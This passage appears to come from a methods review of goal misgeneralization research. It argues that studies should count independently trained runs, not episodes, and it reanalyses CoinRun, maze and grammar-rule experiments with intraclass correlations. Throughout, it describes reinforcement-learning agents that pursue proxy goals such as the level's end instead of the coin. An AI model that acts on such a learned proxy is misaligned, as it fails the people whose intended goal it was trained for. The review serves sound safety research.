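Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102). Each of the 102 observations is a choice made by "the agent". Together they give a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 94%, which is a good measurement of one agent's preference but much weaker evidence about the share of agents from the same training method that would prefer colour to shape. If this were the only run, a method that produced colour-preferring agents just 5% of the time would still have had a one-in-twenty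 chance of giving this result.

Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across "multiple random seeds", but they do not give the number of seeds or the scores of agents trained with the other seeds in the text or captions. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, a later study of a simplified version of this maze, reports that agents whose training differed only in the seed sometimes preferred different objects. The 89% therefore can't be assumed to hold for other agents trained by the same method.

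The same applies to the passable end wall in CoinRun. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the chance that this agent stops at the wall is probably below 3%. That settles Langosco and colleagues' question of whether this agent's behaviour matched its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, but the agent ran past them. Finding out whether most CoinRun agents head right or head for the wall would take more training runs.

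They also measured whether the critic responds to the coin, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. Their error bars are bootstrapped 95% intervals, calculated by recomputing the average on many random resamples of the data. If the resampled data are the images, the intervals reflect how much the average would vary with other images, but not how much it could vary with a critic from another training run.

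An experimenter can also mistake parallel copies of an environment for runs. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent acted in 256 copies of the world at once, but one policy controlled them all, so they count as one run. Shah and colleagues show one randomly picked run and report that other seeds gave the same result. This is enough to support the claim that overcutting can happen, but estimating how long agents typically take to recover would require the recovery times of the other runs.

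Armstrong and colleagues have by far the largest test. Their method is ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary algorithm that works on an agent that has already learned CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end:

1. The agent explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward information.
2. The algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this case one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
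3. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates.

The ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, the prudent version in 65.42%, and a standard agent in 59.13%. A program that repeatedly chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. With this many levels, the standard error of each percentage is about 0.2 points. The 12.6-point gap between the ACE agent and the standard agent is about 42 times the standard error of the difference, so the test clearly shows that this ACE agent gets more coins than this standard agent.

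However, Armstrong and colleagues describe one agent of each kind and don't say how many runs they did. If coin scores vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 8 points, about what Reveron-Fonseca found for task success in his small gridworld, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 11 points, and a 12.6-point gap is unremarkable. If the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, the gap is about two standard deviations of the difference. The spread may well be smaller than that, because agents that ignore the coin all pick it up by accident at a similar rate, but their experiment has no estimate of it.

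The headline comparison is more sensitive to small changes in the standard agent's score. Armstrong and colleagues measure each agent by its advantage over the random program, 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent, and describe this as a more than four-fold improvement. Because 3.63 is a small denominator, the improvement would have been eight-fold if another standard agent had scored 57.5%, and less than three-fold if it had scored 61%.

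ACE also has more sources of random variation than ordinary training. The 50 levels the agent explores, the images it saves and the two reward functions the algorithm produces may all change from run to run. If another run produced two candidates that both rewarded reaching the end of the level, the human would have no useful choice. A fair test would repeat all four steps with new seeds and count how often a candidate that rewards the coin appears. Outsiders can't easily do this because the algorithm is proprietary.

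### Series of arms

In their CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing its position in 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly improved goal generalization, and larger shares improved it further. The missing run count matters here because the claim is about a training method.

A series of arms provides some replication. Every arm needs at least one agent of its own, so several separately trained agents saw some randomly placed coins, and one lucky seed can't explain an improvement that continues across the series. The arm without random coins is the weak point because every comparison depends on it. With six arms and one agent in each, the agent without random coins would have a one-in-six chance of doing worst even if random coins made no difference.

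Langosco and colleagues ran a similar series in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. So the amount of variation needed in training depends on the environment, and the 2% figure is for CoinRun.

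Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a known number of runs. In both training and testing, they varied the range of the coin's possible horizontal positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. They trained 10 agents per arm and evaluated each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end got low rewards when it appeared elsewhere, while agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level generalized to coins anywhere. With this replication, the evidence for the effect, and for the benefit of varying the coin's position, is much stronger than it was from the original experiment alone.

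The two studies disagree on whether agents trained with a fixed coin respond to the coin. Shah and colleagues found that these agents got nearly the same reward when the coin was made invisible, which suggests that they collected visible coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that even agents trained with a fixed coin misgeneralized less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible would.

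The learning algorithms and the ways of measuring differed, so the results may not really conflict. If they do, an average slightly short of complete misgeneralization could mean either that every agent is weakly attracted to the coin or that nine agents in ten ignore it and the tenth has learned to fetch it. These are different facts about the training method, and distinguishing them requires the scores of individual runs.

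### Selecting runs and networks

In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues saved the network periodically and, for each seed, kept the version with the highest mean reward. Each seed still contributes one agent, so the runs remain independent. If they measured reward on ordinary training levels, this selection shouldn't favour either goal, since both earn the same reward there. If they measured it on levels with randomly placed coins, the selection would favour agents that seek the coin. They say only that they evaluated the reward during training, not which levels they used.

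In the experiment with monsters and shields, Shah and colleagues compared agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. They trained 10 agents per episode length for at least 3 billion steps each, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the remaining 8 on 100 episodes each. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely met a situation without monsters in training. They did meet such situations in the 200-step test, where they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes.

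Discarding the best and worst runs keeps a run that failed to learn from distorting the average. It is a poor way to measure how often agents adopt a proxy, because the outlier may be the result of interest. Suppose each run has a one in ten chance of learning to stop collecting shields once the monsters are gone. In ten runs, the most likely outcome is that exactly one does so, with a probability of 39%. That agent would earn the most reward on the long test episodes, so it would be discarded as the best run, and the remaining eight would all pursue the proxy.

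Trimming also narrows the error bars. If run scores are normally distributed, the middle eight of ten have a standard deviation about a quarter smaller than the full population's, and an interval that treats them as an ordinary sample of eight is about a fifth too narrow. Shah and colleagues used bootstrapped 95% intervals but don't say whether they resampled runs or episodes. Resampling episodes would narrow the intervals more than trimming does. With 100 episodes per run, even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 10.9, which would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of 3.3.

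These problems probably don't change the main conclusion, because the difference between the arms is large and fits a simple explanation. They do prevent anyone from using the experiment to estimate a proxy-adoption rate. Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. One exception is the agent that follows a bot through coloured spheres. It already existed from another study and turned out to misgeneralize, but it is only one agent.

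### Training against regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the most complete of these tests of an intervention. They start from a mathematical result about ordinary training, in which the agent maximizes its average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy.

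The theorem establishes that misgeneralization is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias, so the share of runs that end up at the proxy policy has to be measured in experiments.

Their proposed remedy uses regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's return. An adversary chooses levels that maximize the agent's regret, and the agent trains to minimize it. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps supplying those levels. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under any change in the distribution of levels.

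The experiments compare five training methods. One is domain randomization, in which the agent trains on fresh levels from the fixed distribution. The other four approximate the adversary by keeping a store of 4,096 high-regret levels for the agent to replay:

- PLR fills its store only with levels sampled from the training distribution.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits can multiply distinguishing levels but can't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.
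- Each of the two comes in one version that estimates the best achievable return from the highest return so far on that level, and in another that calculates it exactly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each method with shares of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, as well as with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Their running times imply about 11 different shares and 880 training runs in total. Each arm has only 8, 3 or 5 runs, depending on the environment, because the runs are spread over so many arms.

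The evaluation at the end of training ran every agent on 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps each. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so each agent played at least four episodes per level. The plots show the mean over seeds, with one standard error shaded on either side. This is the right calculation for a claim about a training method.

Domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, but 1% was enough in cheese on a dish. All four regret-based methods generalized correctly in the corner maze at 1%. The version of ACCEL that calculates the best return exactly was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. The version that estimates the best return did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute to biased estimates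 of regret.

The number of seeds limits how much a single comparison between two arms can prove. When every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, the most extreme split possible, a permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0002 with eight runs per arm, 0.008 with five and 0.10 with three. With three runs per arm, no result in cheese on a dish at a single share of distinguishing levels can reach the conventional 0.05 by this test. The evidence there is that separately trained agents show the same ordering of methods at neighbouring shares.

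It is also easy to read too much into the shaded bands. If scores are normally distributed, a band of one standard error on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean 65% of the time with eight seeds, 63% with five and 58% with three. When runs split into two groups, three seeds may all fall in the same group, which makes the band almost disappear.

Chance also affects which levels a run includes. At the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a domain randomization run of 200 million steps includes about 1.6 million levels. If 1 in 100,000 is distinguishing, a run will have about 16 of them on average, but some runs will have 10 and others 22. These levels may come early, before the agent has settled into going to the corner, or late. Methods that store levels can replay one of them many times, so which ones turn up, and when, could matter even more for those methods.

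### What a mean over seeds hides

The average return of domain randomization on distinguishing levels falls as the share of those levels falls. An average halfway down could mean that half the runs pursue the cheese and half the corner, or that every run pursues the cheese on some levels and the corner on others. The proxy-adoption rate is very different in these two cases. If the runs split, the next agent will either pursue the intended goal or be badly misaligned with it, and a test of a few episodes will show which. But if every agent is mixed, a short test may miss the levels on which it fails.

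The standard error gives a way to check. Suppose that runs which fully adopt the proxy have an average return *a*, and runs which fully pursue the intended goal have an average return *b*. If N runs have a mean of *m* and every run scores either *a* or *b*, the standard error is

√[(*m* − *a*)(*b* − *m*) / (N − 1)]

No other set of scores between *a* and *b* with the same mean has a larger standard error. For example, let *a* be 0.1, *b* be 0.8 and the mean of eight runs be 0.45. A clean split gives a standard error of 0.13. If the published band is about that wide, nearly all the runs are at one extreme or the other, and if it is much narrower, most of them are in between. The two arms at the ends of the series can supply *a* and *b*, since agents trained with no distinguishing levels show the return of the proxy policy and agents trained only on distinguishing levels show roughly the highest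 return to expect. (Some test levels can't be solved, so the highest return is below 1.)

The check is rough with three seeds, and it fails if the two extremes vary a lot between runs. Keys and chests is an even harder case because the proxy there is to collect more keys than the agent needs, which an agent can do to any degree.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have some evidence that an intermediate average can arise within a single agent that succeeds on some levels and fails on others. For the corner maze, they took the agent from the first of the eight seeds in each arm, tested it on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese, and plotted the results as a heatmap of the maze. With more advanced methods or more distinguishing levels in training, the agents succeeded for more of the cheese positions, though some agents still failed in parts of the maze.

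Always using the first seed prevents anyone from picking the best-looking heatmap. But each heatmap shows one agent on one wall layout, so it establishes the position of a blind spot only for that agent. The seven other agents in the same arm might have blind spots elsewhere or none at all. The progression over dozens of arms is reasonable evidence for the general trend, since each arm's heatmap comes from a different run.

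In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, an experimenter's choices can decide whether runs split between the two objects. The mouse's view of the maze consists of several layers, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which makes the dish easier to learn as a proxy. When they used one layer for each, all methods were somewhat robust to misgeneralization, even with few levels that distinguished the cheese from the dish. With one layer each and no distinguishing levels, the two objects are interchangeable in training, so agents should go to the cheese half the time on average. The mean return would be similar whether half the runs always went to the cheese or every run went to whichever object was closer. If the runs split evenly, three seeds will all choose the same object a quarter of the time, and it will look as if the training method reliably produces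 one goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also averaged the proxy return over seeds, and it was high where the true return was low. But two separate averages don't show whether the runs with high proxy return are the same ones with low true return. A scatter plot with one point per run would show this. Runs split between the two goals would form two clusters, and mixed agents would appear as points in the middle.

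Only some of their additional experiments use new runs. To see whether more training would help in cheese on a dish, they continued training to 500 million steps, and to 1,500 million for domain randomization. At a share of 1 in 1,000, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Judging by their accounting of computing time, these were continuations of the runs from the main experiment, with three seeds per arm. The later measurements show how those agents developed, but they come from the same agents, so they don't independently confirm the main result.

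By contrast, their tests of other ways of editing levels required training new agents. Edits that could create distinguishing levels prevented misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained none. Edits that tended to turn distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones did worse than the edits in the main experiment. The researchers had predicted both results, and correct predictions about newly trained agents are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than more episodes would have been.

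The design supports the claim that regret-based training reduces goal misgeneralization in these three environments when distinguishing levels are rare but not absent. The support is strongest in the corner maze, which has eight seeds. It is weaker for the ranking of the regret-based methods, where gaps are smaller and some arms have three runs. The experiments do not provide a proxy-adoption rate for any method.

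### Publishing a score for every run

Surveys by Hurlbert and by Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò showed that the typical mistake in biology is to count the wrong unit as the sample size. Goal misgeneralization studies that state their seed counts do better. Shah and colleagues averaged over ten seeds in CoinRun, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated their standard errors from seeds. The more common shortcomings in goal misgeneralization research are that studies use few runs or don't state how many, and that they report only the average.

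Missing run counts are the easier problem to fix, since the experimenters already know them. Langosco and colleagues released their environments and training code, so others can train new CoinRun agents. But finding out how many of the original runs produced agents that preferred the gem requires the original scores.

A file of per-run results would be small. Eight agents tested on the same 256 levels give 2,048 averages per arm, which is enough to estimate the run variance. With that file, anyone could choose a threshold, count adopters or look for two clusters without relying on the original analysis.

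*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* comes with a release of trained models, experiment data and code. One of the data sets has a row for each of 512 agents. Its 22 columns hold a preference measure and a capability measure for each of 11 test settings.

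## Experiments that repeat one training procedure with many seeds

Counting runs matters only if agents trained by the same procedure differ, which researchers can test by repeating the procedure with many seeds. CoinRun agents are slow to train, so most researchers who have trained dozens or thousands of copies used tasks that need less compute, such as toy grammars and image classification. Reinforcement learning has one famous example, but its test conditions are the same as its training conditions.

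### Ten identical reinforcement learning runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to make a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run. All ten used the TRPO algorithm with the same settings, and only the random seed varied. The team split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves were far apart, and a t-test between the groups, averaged over the course of training, gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was better.

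The comparison sets five runs against five runs, so it isn't pseudoreplication. If the split was random, a valid test should give such a small p-value about once in 600 tries. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the most lopsided puts the five best in one group. For ten runs with normally distributed scores, that split typically gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the result is about as extreme as if someone had sorted the runs by score before splitting them. It shows that two groups of five runs of the same procedure can look very different, but not how often they do. Henderson and colleagues were worried about published comparisons that average fewer than five runs or keep only the best few, and both practices make such chance differences more likely.

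The spread between runs also depends heavily on the algorithm and the task, so researchers can't measure it once and reuse it for the next experiment. On another simulated robot, Hopper, the 95% interval for TRPO's average return was 2,854 to 3,076, within 4% of the mean. For a different algorithm, DDPG, it was 607 to 2,370.

These scores are ordinary returns in the agents' training environment. A low return shows that an agent has learned less than the others, but not whether it has learned a different goal.

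### Two grammar rules that fit the same training sentences

The closest analogue of proxy adoption comes from linguistics, where McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained neural networks to turn statements into questions in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* English does this by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "the cat does purr" becomes "does the cat purr". A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first. All the questions in the training data fit both rules.

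The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "the cat that doesn't bite does purr". The correct question starts with "does", but the first-auxiliary rule's question starts with "doesn't". In goal misgeneralization terms, the main-verb rule is the intended goal, the first-auxiliary rule is the proxy, and these sentences are distinguishing levels. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. For most architectures, more than 98% of the questions started with one of the two auxiliaries, so a wrong first word nearly always indicated the proxy rule.

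They trained 100 networks of each architecture. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. One architecture was a simple recurrent network with content-based attention, which lets the network look back at particular input words. Its median run got every ordinary test sentence completely right. On the distinguishing sentences, the median share of questions that followed the correct rule was 0.64, and the share ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds.

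A single run of this architecture could have supported either conclusion. With the same kind of attention, the median network built from gated recurrent units (GRUs) scored 0.17, the same as the lowest-scoring simple recurrent network. An experimenter who ran each architecture once could have found no difference between them, even though their medians are 47 points apart.

For this architecture, the seed strongly affected how often a network followed the proxy, but all 100 networks followed each rule on some of the sentences. Even the most consistent network followed its less-used rule on about a tenth of them.

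McCoy and colleagues print medians and this one range in the paper and put the individual results of more than 3,500 models on a website. The range and the median are enough to put an upper limit on the intraclass correlation. The variation between runs would be greatest if half the networks scored 0.17 and half 0.90, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.54. If the scores instead follow a bell curve, 100 of them should span about five standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.15 and the intraclass correlation about 0.09. Even at 0.09, 1,000 test sentences from one such network carry only about as much information about the architecture as 11 independent ones.

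### High and low clusters

Other experiments have found results closer to a split between runs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. Ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and were perfect on sums of the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly.

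The headline result, more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, is the best of ten trials. Reporting the best trial is a fair way to show that a transformer can learn the task, but it gives little information about how often training succeeds. If each run had only a one in ten chance of learning to add long numbers, at least one of ten runs would still succeed 65% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also trained 15 models by combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders. The data order made a big difference even when the initial weights were the same, yet some initial weights did well under almost every order. If good initial weights also stay good when something else about training changes, giving both arms of an experiment the same seeds will remove part of the noise, but three sets of weights are too few to rely on.

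Ten runs can show that results vary but are too few to show how they are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each of many model sizes. In one task, the models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on sums of 40 digits. None of the smallest models succeeded. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split abruptly into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the models got bigger still, the share of runs in the high-accuracy cluster rose gradually to a majority.

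They counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%, and tracked the share of successful runs separately from the average accuracy of those runs. These two measures correspond to a proxy-adoption rate and a proxy score, and a change in either can move the overall average. In another task, counting, average accuracy fell over some range of increasing model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the average accuracy of the successful runs did not fall.

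Zhao and colleagues followed individual seeds across model sizes and found that, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sudden jump in ability and another a steady climb. An experimenter with one run per size would have missed the gradual change. The same problem could arise in a series of CoinRun arms that place the coin randomly more and more often. With one agent per arm, a slow rise in the share of agents that go for the coin would look like a threshold.

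The scoring could have produced the clusters, because a 40-digit sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, which exaggerates small differences between models. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the largest loss (the penalty for giving the right digit too little probability) on any digit of the answer, which varies smoothly. The runs still formed two clusters, as did copies of a pretrained language model whose last layer had been reset at random. Scoring could also exaggerate differences in goal experiments. An agent with a slight but consistent lean towards the yellow gem will pick it nearly every time, so agents whose networks differ only a little could get proxy scores near 0% and 100%. Their behaviour would really differ, but the split would be a bad guide to how hard it is to move an agent from one group to the other.

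In one study of vision models, the groups were consistent across several tests. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to classify two objects in an image as the same or different. Every run began from the same weights, pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, so the seeds changed only the order of the training examples. Each network trained on one kind of object, such as squiggles, and was then tested on three other kinds, including handwritten characters and photographs.

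Four of five transformers trained on squiggles were nearly perfect on the three new kinds of object, and the fifth did substantially worse on all three. Of five ResNets trained on handwritten characters, three scored above 80% on the new objects and two scored well below the others on all three test sets. Each test set had 6,400 images, so sampling noise doesn't explain the low scores. The same networks did badly on every test, so the data order had determined something about each network that affected its performance across tests.

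This evidence is limited. One low run in five is compatible with 0.5% to 72% of all runs being low. Tartaglini and colleagues tested eight combinations of network and training objects with this kind of pretraining, and only two showed a gap on all three tests. Others had a gap on one or two tests. It's also unclear what the low group had learned instead. The paper's main results are medians over five seeds, which are unaffected by how badly the worst two do. The gap appeared in the plot of individual seeds.

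### Runs that keep changing

Sorting runs into groups assumes that each run has settled by the end of training. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this assumption with transformers on the same question-formation task. They trained models with 50 random seeds on each mixture of data and recorded accuracy on the distinguishing sentences every 2,000 steps, up to step 300,000.

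Their models learned to form questions and to copy statements. The statements could contain a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about the cat, and a network that tracks only word order will handle these badly. By changing the share of such statements, Qin and colleagues could tilt training towards one rule or the other, even though every training question fit both rules.

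When 99% of the statements were simple, the runs consistently ended at 0%, meaning they followed the first-auxiliary rule every time. When all the statements had a clause in the middle, most runs learned the correct rule, but replacing just 1% of those statements with simple ones made runs noticeably less likely to learn it. With mixed data, different seeds learned different rules.

Many runs also never settled. Qin and colleagues measured each run's instability as the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint (a saved version of the network) to the next. The stable runs all ended at 0% or 100% accuracy, whatever the data mixture. The accuracy of the unstable runs swung back and forth, in some cases until the end of training. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it followed either rule. The final accuracies formed two clear clusters only after Qin and colleagues excluded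 the unstable runs.

Unstable runs, in which the agent is still changing late in training, complicate the all-or-nothing picture. An experimenter measuring a training method's proxy-adoption rate has to include them, because the method produced them too. If such a run scores near 90% at half of its late checkpoints and near 10% at the other half, its classification depends on when training stops. Averaging the checkpoints gives 50%, which is not close to the score of any of them. Testing a handful of late checkpoints shows which agents were still changing, but it doesn't replace training more runs.

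Choosing the checkpoint by its training performance doesn't help either, because the training loss and the accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed stable throughout these swings and were the same across seeds. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward, for example, amounts to picking a random point in the swing.

Short training runs can also fail to show the differences between seeds. On the original data for this task, every run was at 0% when the training loss levelled off. The seeds diverged later, when some runs began to follow the correct rule. Stopping when the loss levelled off would have given a proxy-adoption rate of 100% and no variation between runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a similar delay in cheese on a dish.

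A medium score can also be stable. When the statements with a clause in the middle had fewer than five different sentence structures, the networks settled without adopting either rule. They applied the correct rule to structures like those they had seen, but got only about 25% right on unfamiliar structures, the level of random guessing. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the correct rule. So an average of 50% can come from a network whose score is still swinging or from a settled network that handles only some sentences. Agents that find the cheese only in certain parts of the maze are an example of the second case.

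Both Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues found that seeds disagreed most in the middle of a range, where the model was barely big enough or the data favoured neither rule clearly. This makes weak interventions harder to test. A few runs are enough to detect an effect if nearly every control agent adopts the proxy and nearly every treated agent doesn't, but experimenters with a weaker intervention are likely to be working in the middle of the range, where the variance between runs is largest.

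### Lucky seeds that don't stay lucky

Results are very different in image classification. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 60,000 runs for each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the best run was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

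To find out whether the good runs were better in general, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage came from chance success on particular images. He estimated that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs. After only 4 passes through the training data, that standard deviation was 0.52 points, and runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

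His figures for the long runs are enough to work out the sources of variance in whether a random network gets a random image right. About 60% of the variance comes from some images being harder than others, and nearly all the rest comes from particular networks failing on particular images. Differences in the overall quality of the networks account for about 0.0002%.

The seed still affected which images each network classified correctly, but these effects were nearly independent from image to image and averaged out over thousands of images. Jordan gives the example of two test images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs classified correctly. If successes on the two were independent, 21.97% of the runs should have got both right, and 21.83% did. A goal misgeneralization experiment behaves the same way if agents from different seeds ignore the coin on different levels but equally often overall.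 In that case, testing each agent on more levels is nearly as useful as training more agents.

The variation between seeds is also hard to attribute to any one source of randomness. After 64 passes, varying only the initial weights produced as much spread in accuracy as varying the weights, the data order and the random changes to the images together. In another test, a single weight was multiplied by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. So an experimenter who fixes the initial weights and varies only the data order still gets separate runs, which fits what Tartaglini and colleagues saw. These results also make pairing arms by seed look less promising, because changing the training method disturbs a run far more than a tiny change to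 one weight.

Jordan warns that the reassuring result fails when training is unstable, as in fine-tuning the larger version of the language model BERT, or when the test data differ from the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and compared them on several test sets. The standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.034 points on the standard validation images and 0.257 points on a set of sketches, which is 57 times the variance. It was about 0.18 points on two other shifted sets. Jordan says the reason is unknown.

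Although the variance grew so much, the results on sketches are still far from splitting into clusters. A shift from photographs to sketches makes the task harder, but it doesn't separate two simple rules that worked equally well in training. A classifier probably relies on many cues, and the seed may change the weight of each without changing their combined effect much. If so, the variation between runs depends less on how much the test data differ from the training data than on whether training left a major choice between rules undetermined.

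### Estimates of the intraclass correlation

Networks trained to the same accuracy can differ widely in how often their answers can be proven robust to small changes in the input. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks with different seeds to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that no change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. At one such size, the program succeeded for 54.3 images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 between seeds, while the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Robustness scores varied much less, by 4.9 to 11.8 points, for networks that look for frost in images of Mars.

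These results don't concern goals, but they are a useful check on the method. The digit results give an intraclass correlation of about 0.33. If that is right, a network's scores on two halves of 50 images each should correlate at about 0.96. Le and Cao split the images this way and found correlations of roughly that size for the digits, but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images.

The table gives estimates for the experiments that report enough data to calculate one. The last row covers only runs that Qin and colleagues count as committed to a rule, meaning accuracy above 95% or below 5%, and assumes that these runs are evenly divided between the two rules.

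| Experiment | Runs | Spread between runs | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 60,000 | Standard deviation 0.033 points | 0.000002 |
| Jordan, ImageNet networks on sketches | 1,000 | Standard deviation 0.257 points | 0.00003 to 0.00007 |
| Le and Cao, robustness on Mars images | 10 | Standard deviation 4.9 to 11.8 points | 0.05 or less |
| Le and Cao, robustness on digits | 10 | Standard deviation 20.5 to 28.9 points | 0.24 to 0.33 |
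| McCoy and colleagues, simple recurrent network | 100 | Scores from 17% to 90% | 0.09 for a bell curve, at most 0.54 |
| Qin and colleagues, committed runs | 50 per mixture | Scores near 0% or 100% | 0.81 or more |

(The estimate for the sketches assumes an average accuracy somewhere between 10% and 90%.)

At these values, the effective sample size of five runs can reach 2.5 million independent test items on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In the grammar task, it can reach about 55 if the scores follow a bell curve and 6 if each run consistently follows one rule or the other. An experimenter cannot tell which of these applies from general claims about neural networks and seeds.

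The bottom rows are probably not typical of tasks with a shift. McCoy and colleagues picked that architecture to illustrate how much seeds can matter, and Qin and colleagues designed their mixtures to make two rules compete. But goal misgeneralization researchers choose their setups in much the same way, so their experiments probably belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

### From grammar rules to agents with goals

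The grammar experiments have the main features of a goal misgeneralization experiment. Two rules fit the training questions equally well, and the test contains only cases where the rules disagree. All the networks that Qin and colleagues trained were perfect on ordinary cases. So was McCoy and colleagues' median simple recurrent network with content-based attention, though some of their other architectures made many mistakes on those cases. Most of their architectures also stayed competent at test time, in that they nearly always moved one of the two auxiliaries.

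The other tasks have less in common with goal misgeneralization. A transformer that can't add 40-digit numbers may lack the skill, which would be a capability failure rather than a sign that it learned a different goal. The same is true of the vision models that did badly on new objects. These experiments are evidence that one training procedure can produce two kinds of network, but the networks that fail aren't necessarily pursuing a goal.

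None of the grammar, arithmetic or vision experiments involves an agent. A network that forms a question makes one decisive choice, while an agent in a maze makes up to a couple of hundred and can turn round halfway. The colour-versus-shape maze study is a better match, and its agents' preferences also varied by seed. Its released scores can be used to examine the shape of the distribution directly.

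Reinforcement learning also differs in that an agent's actions determine its training data, whereas the grammar networks saw the same sentences whatever they did. This hardly matters when the coin is always at the end of the level, because agents that seek the coin and agents that run right have the same experiences. It could matter a lot once a few levels have the coin elsewhere. An agent that already has the habit of running right will miss many of those coins, and with them the rewards that could have changed the habit. Another agent that happens to meet such a level before the habit forms may learn to look for coins and then find more of them. Chance events early in training could therefore make reinforcement learning runs differ from each other more than runs on a fixed set of sentences do.

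## Language models: pretraining runs, fine-tuning runs and sampled answers

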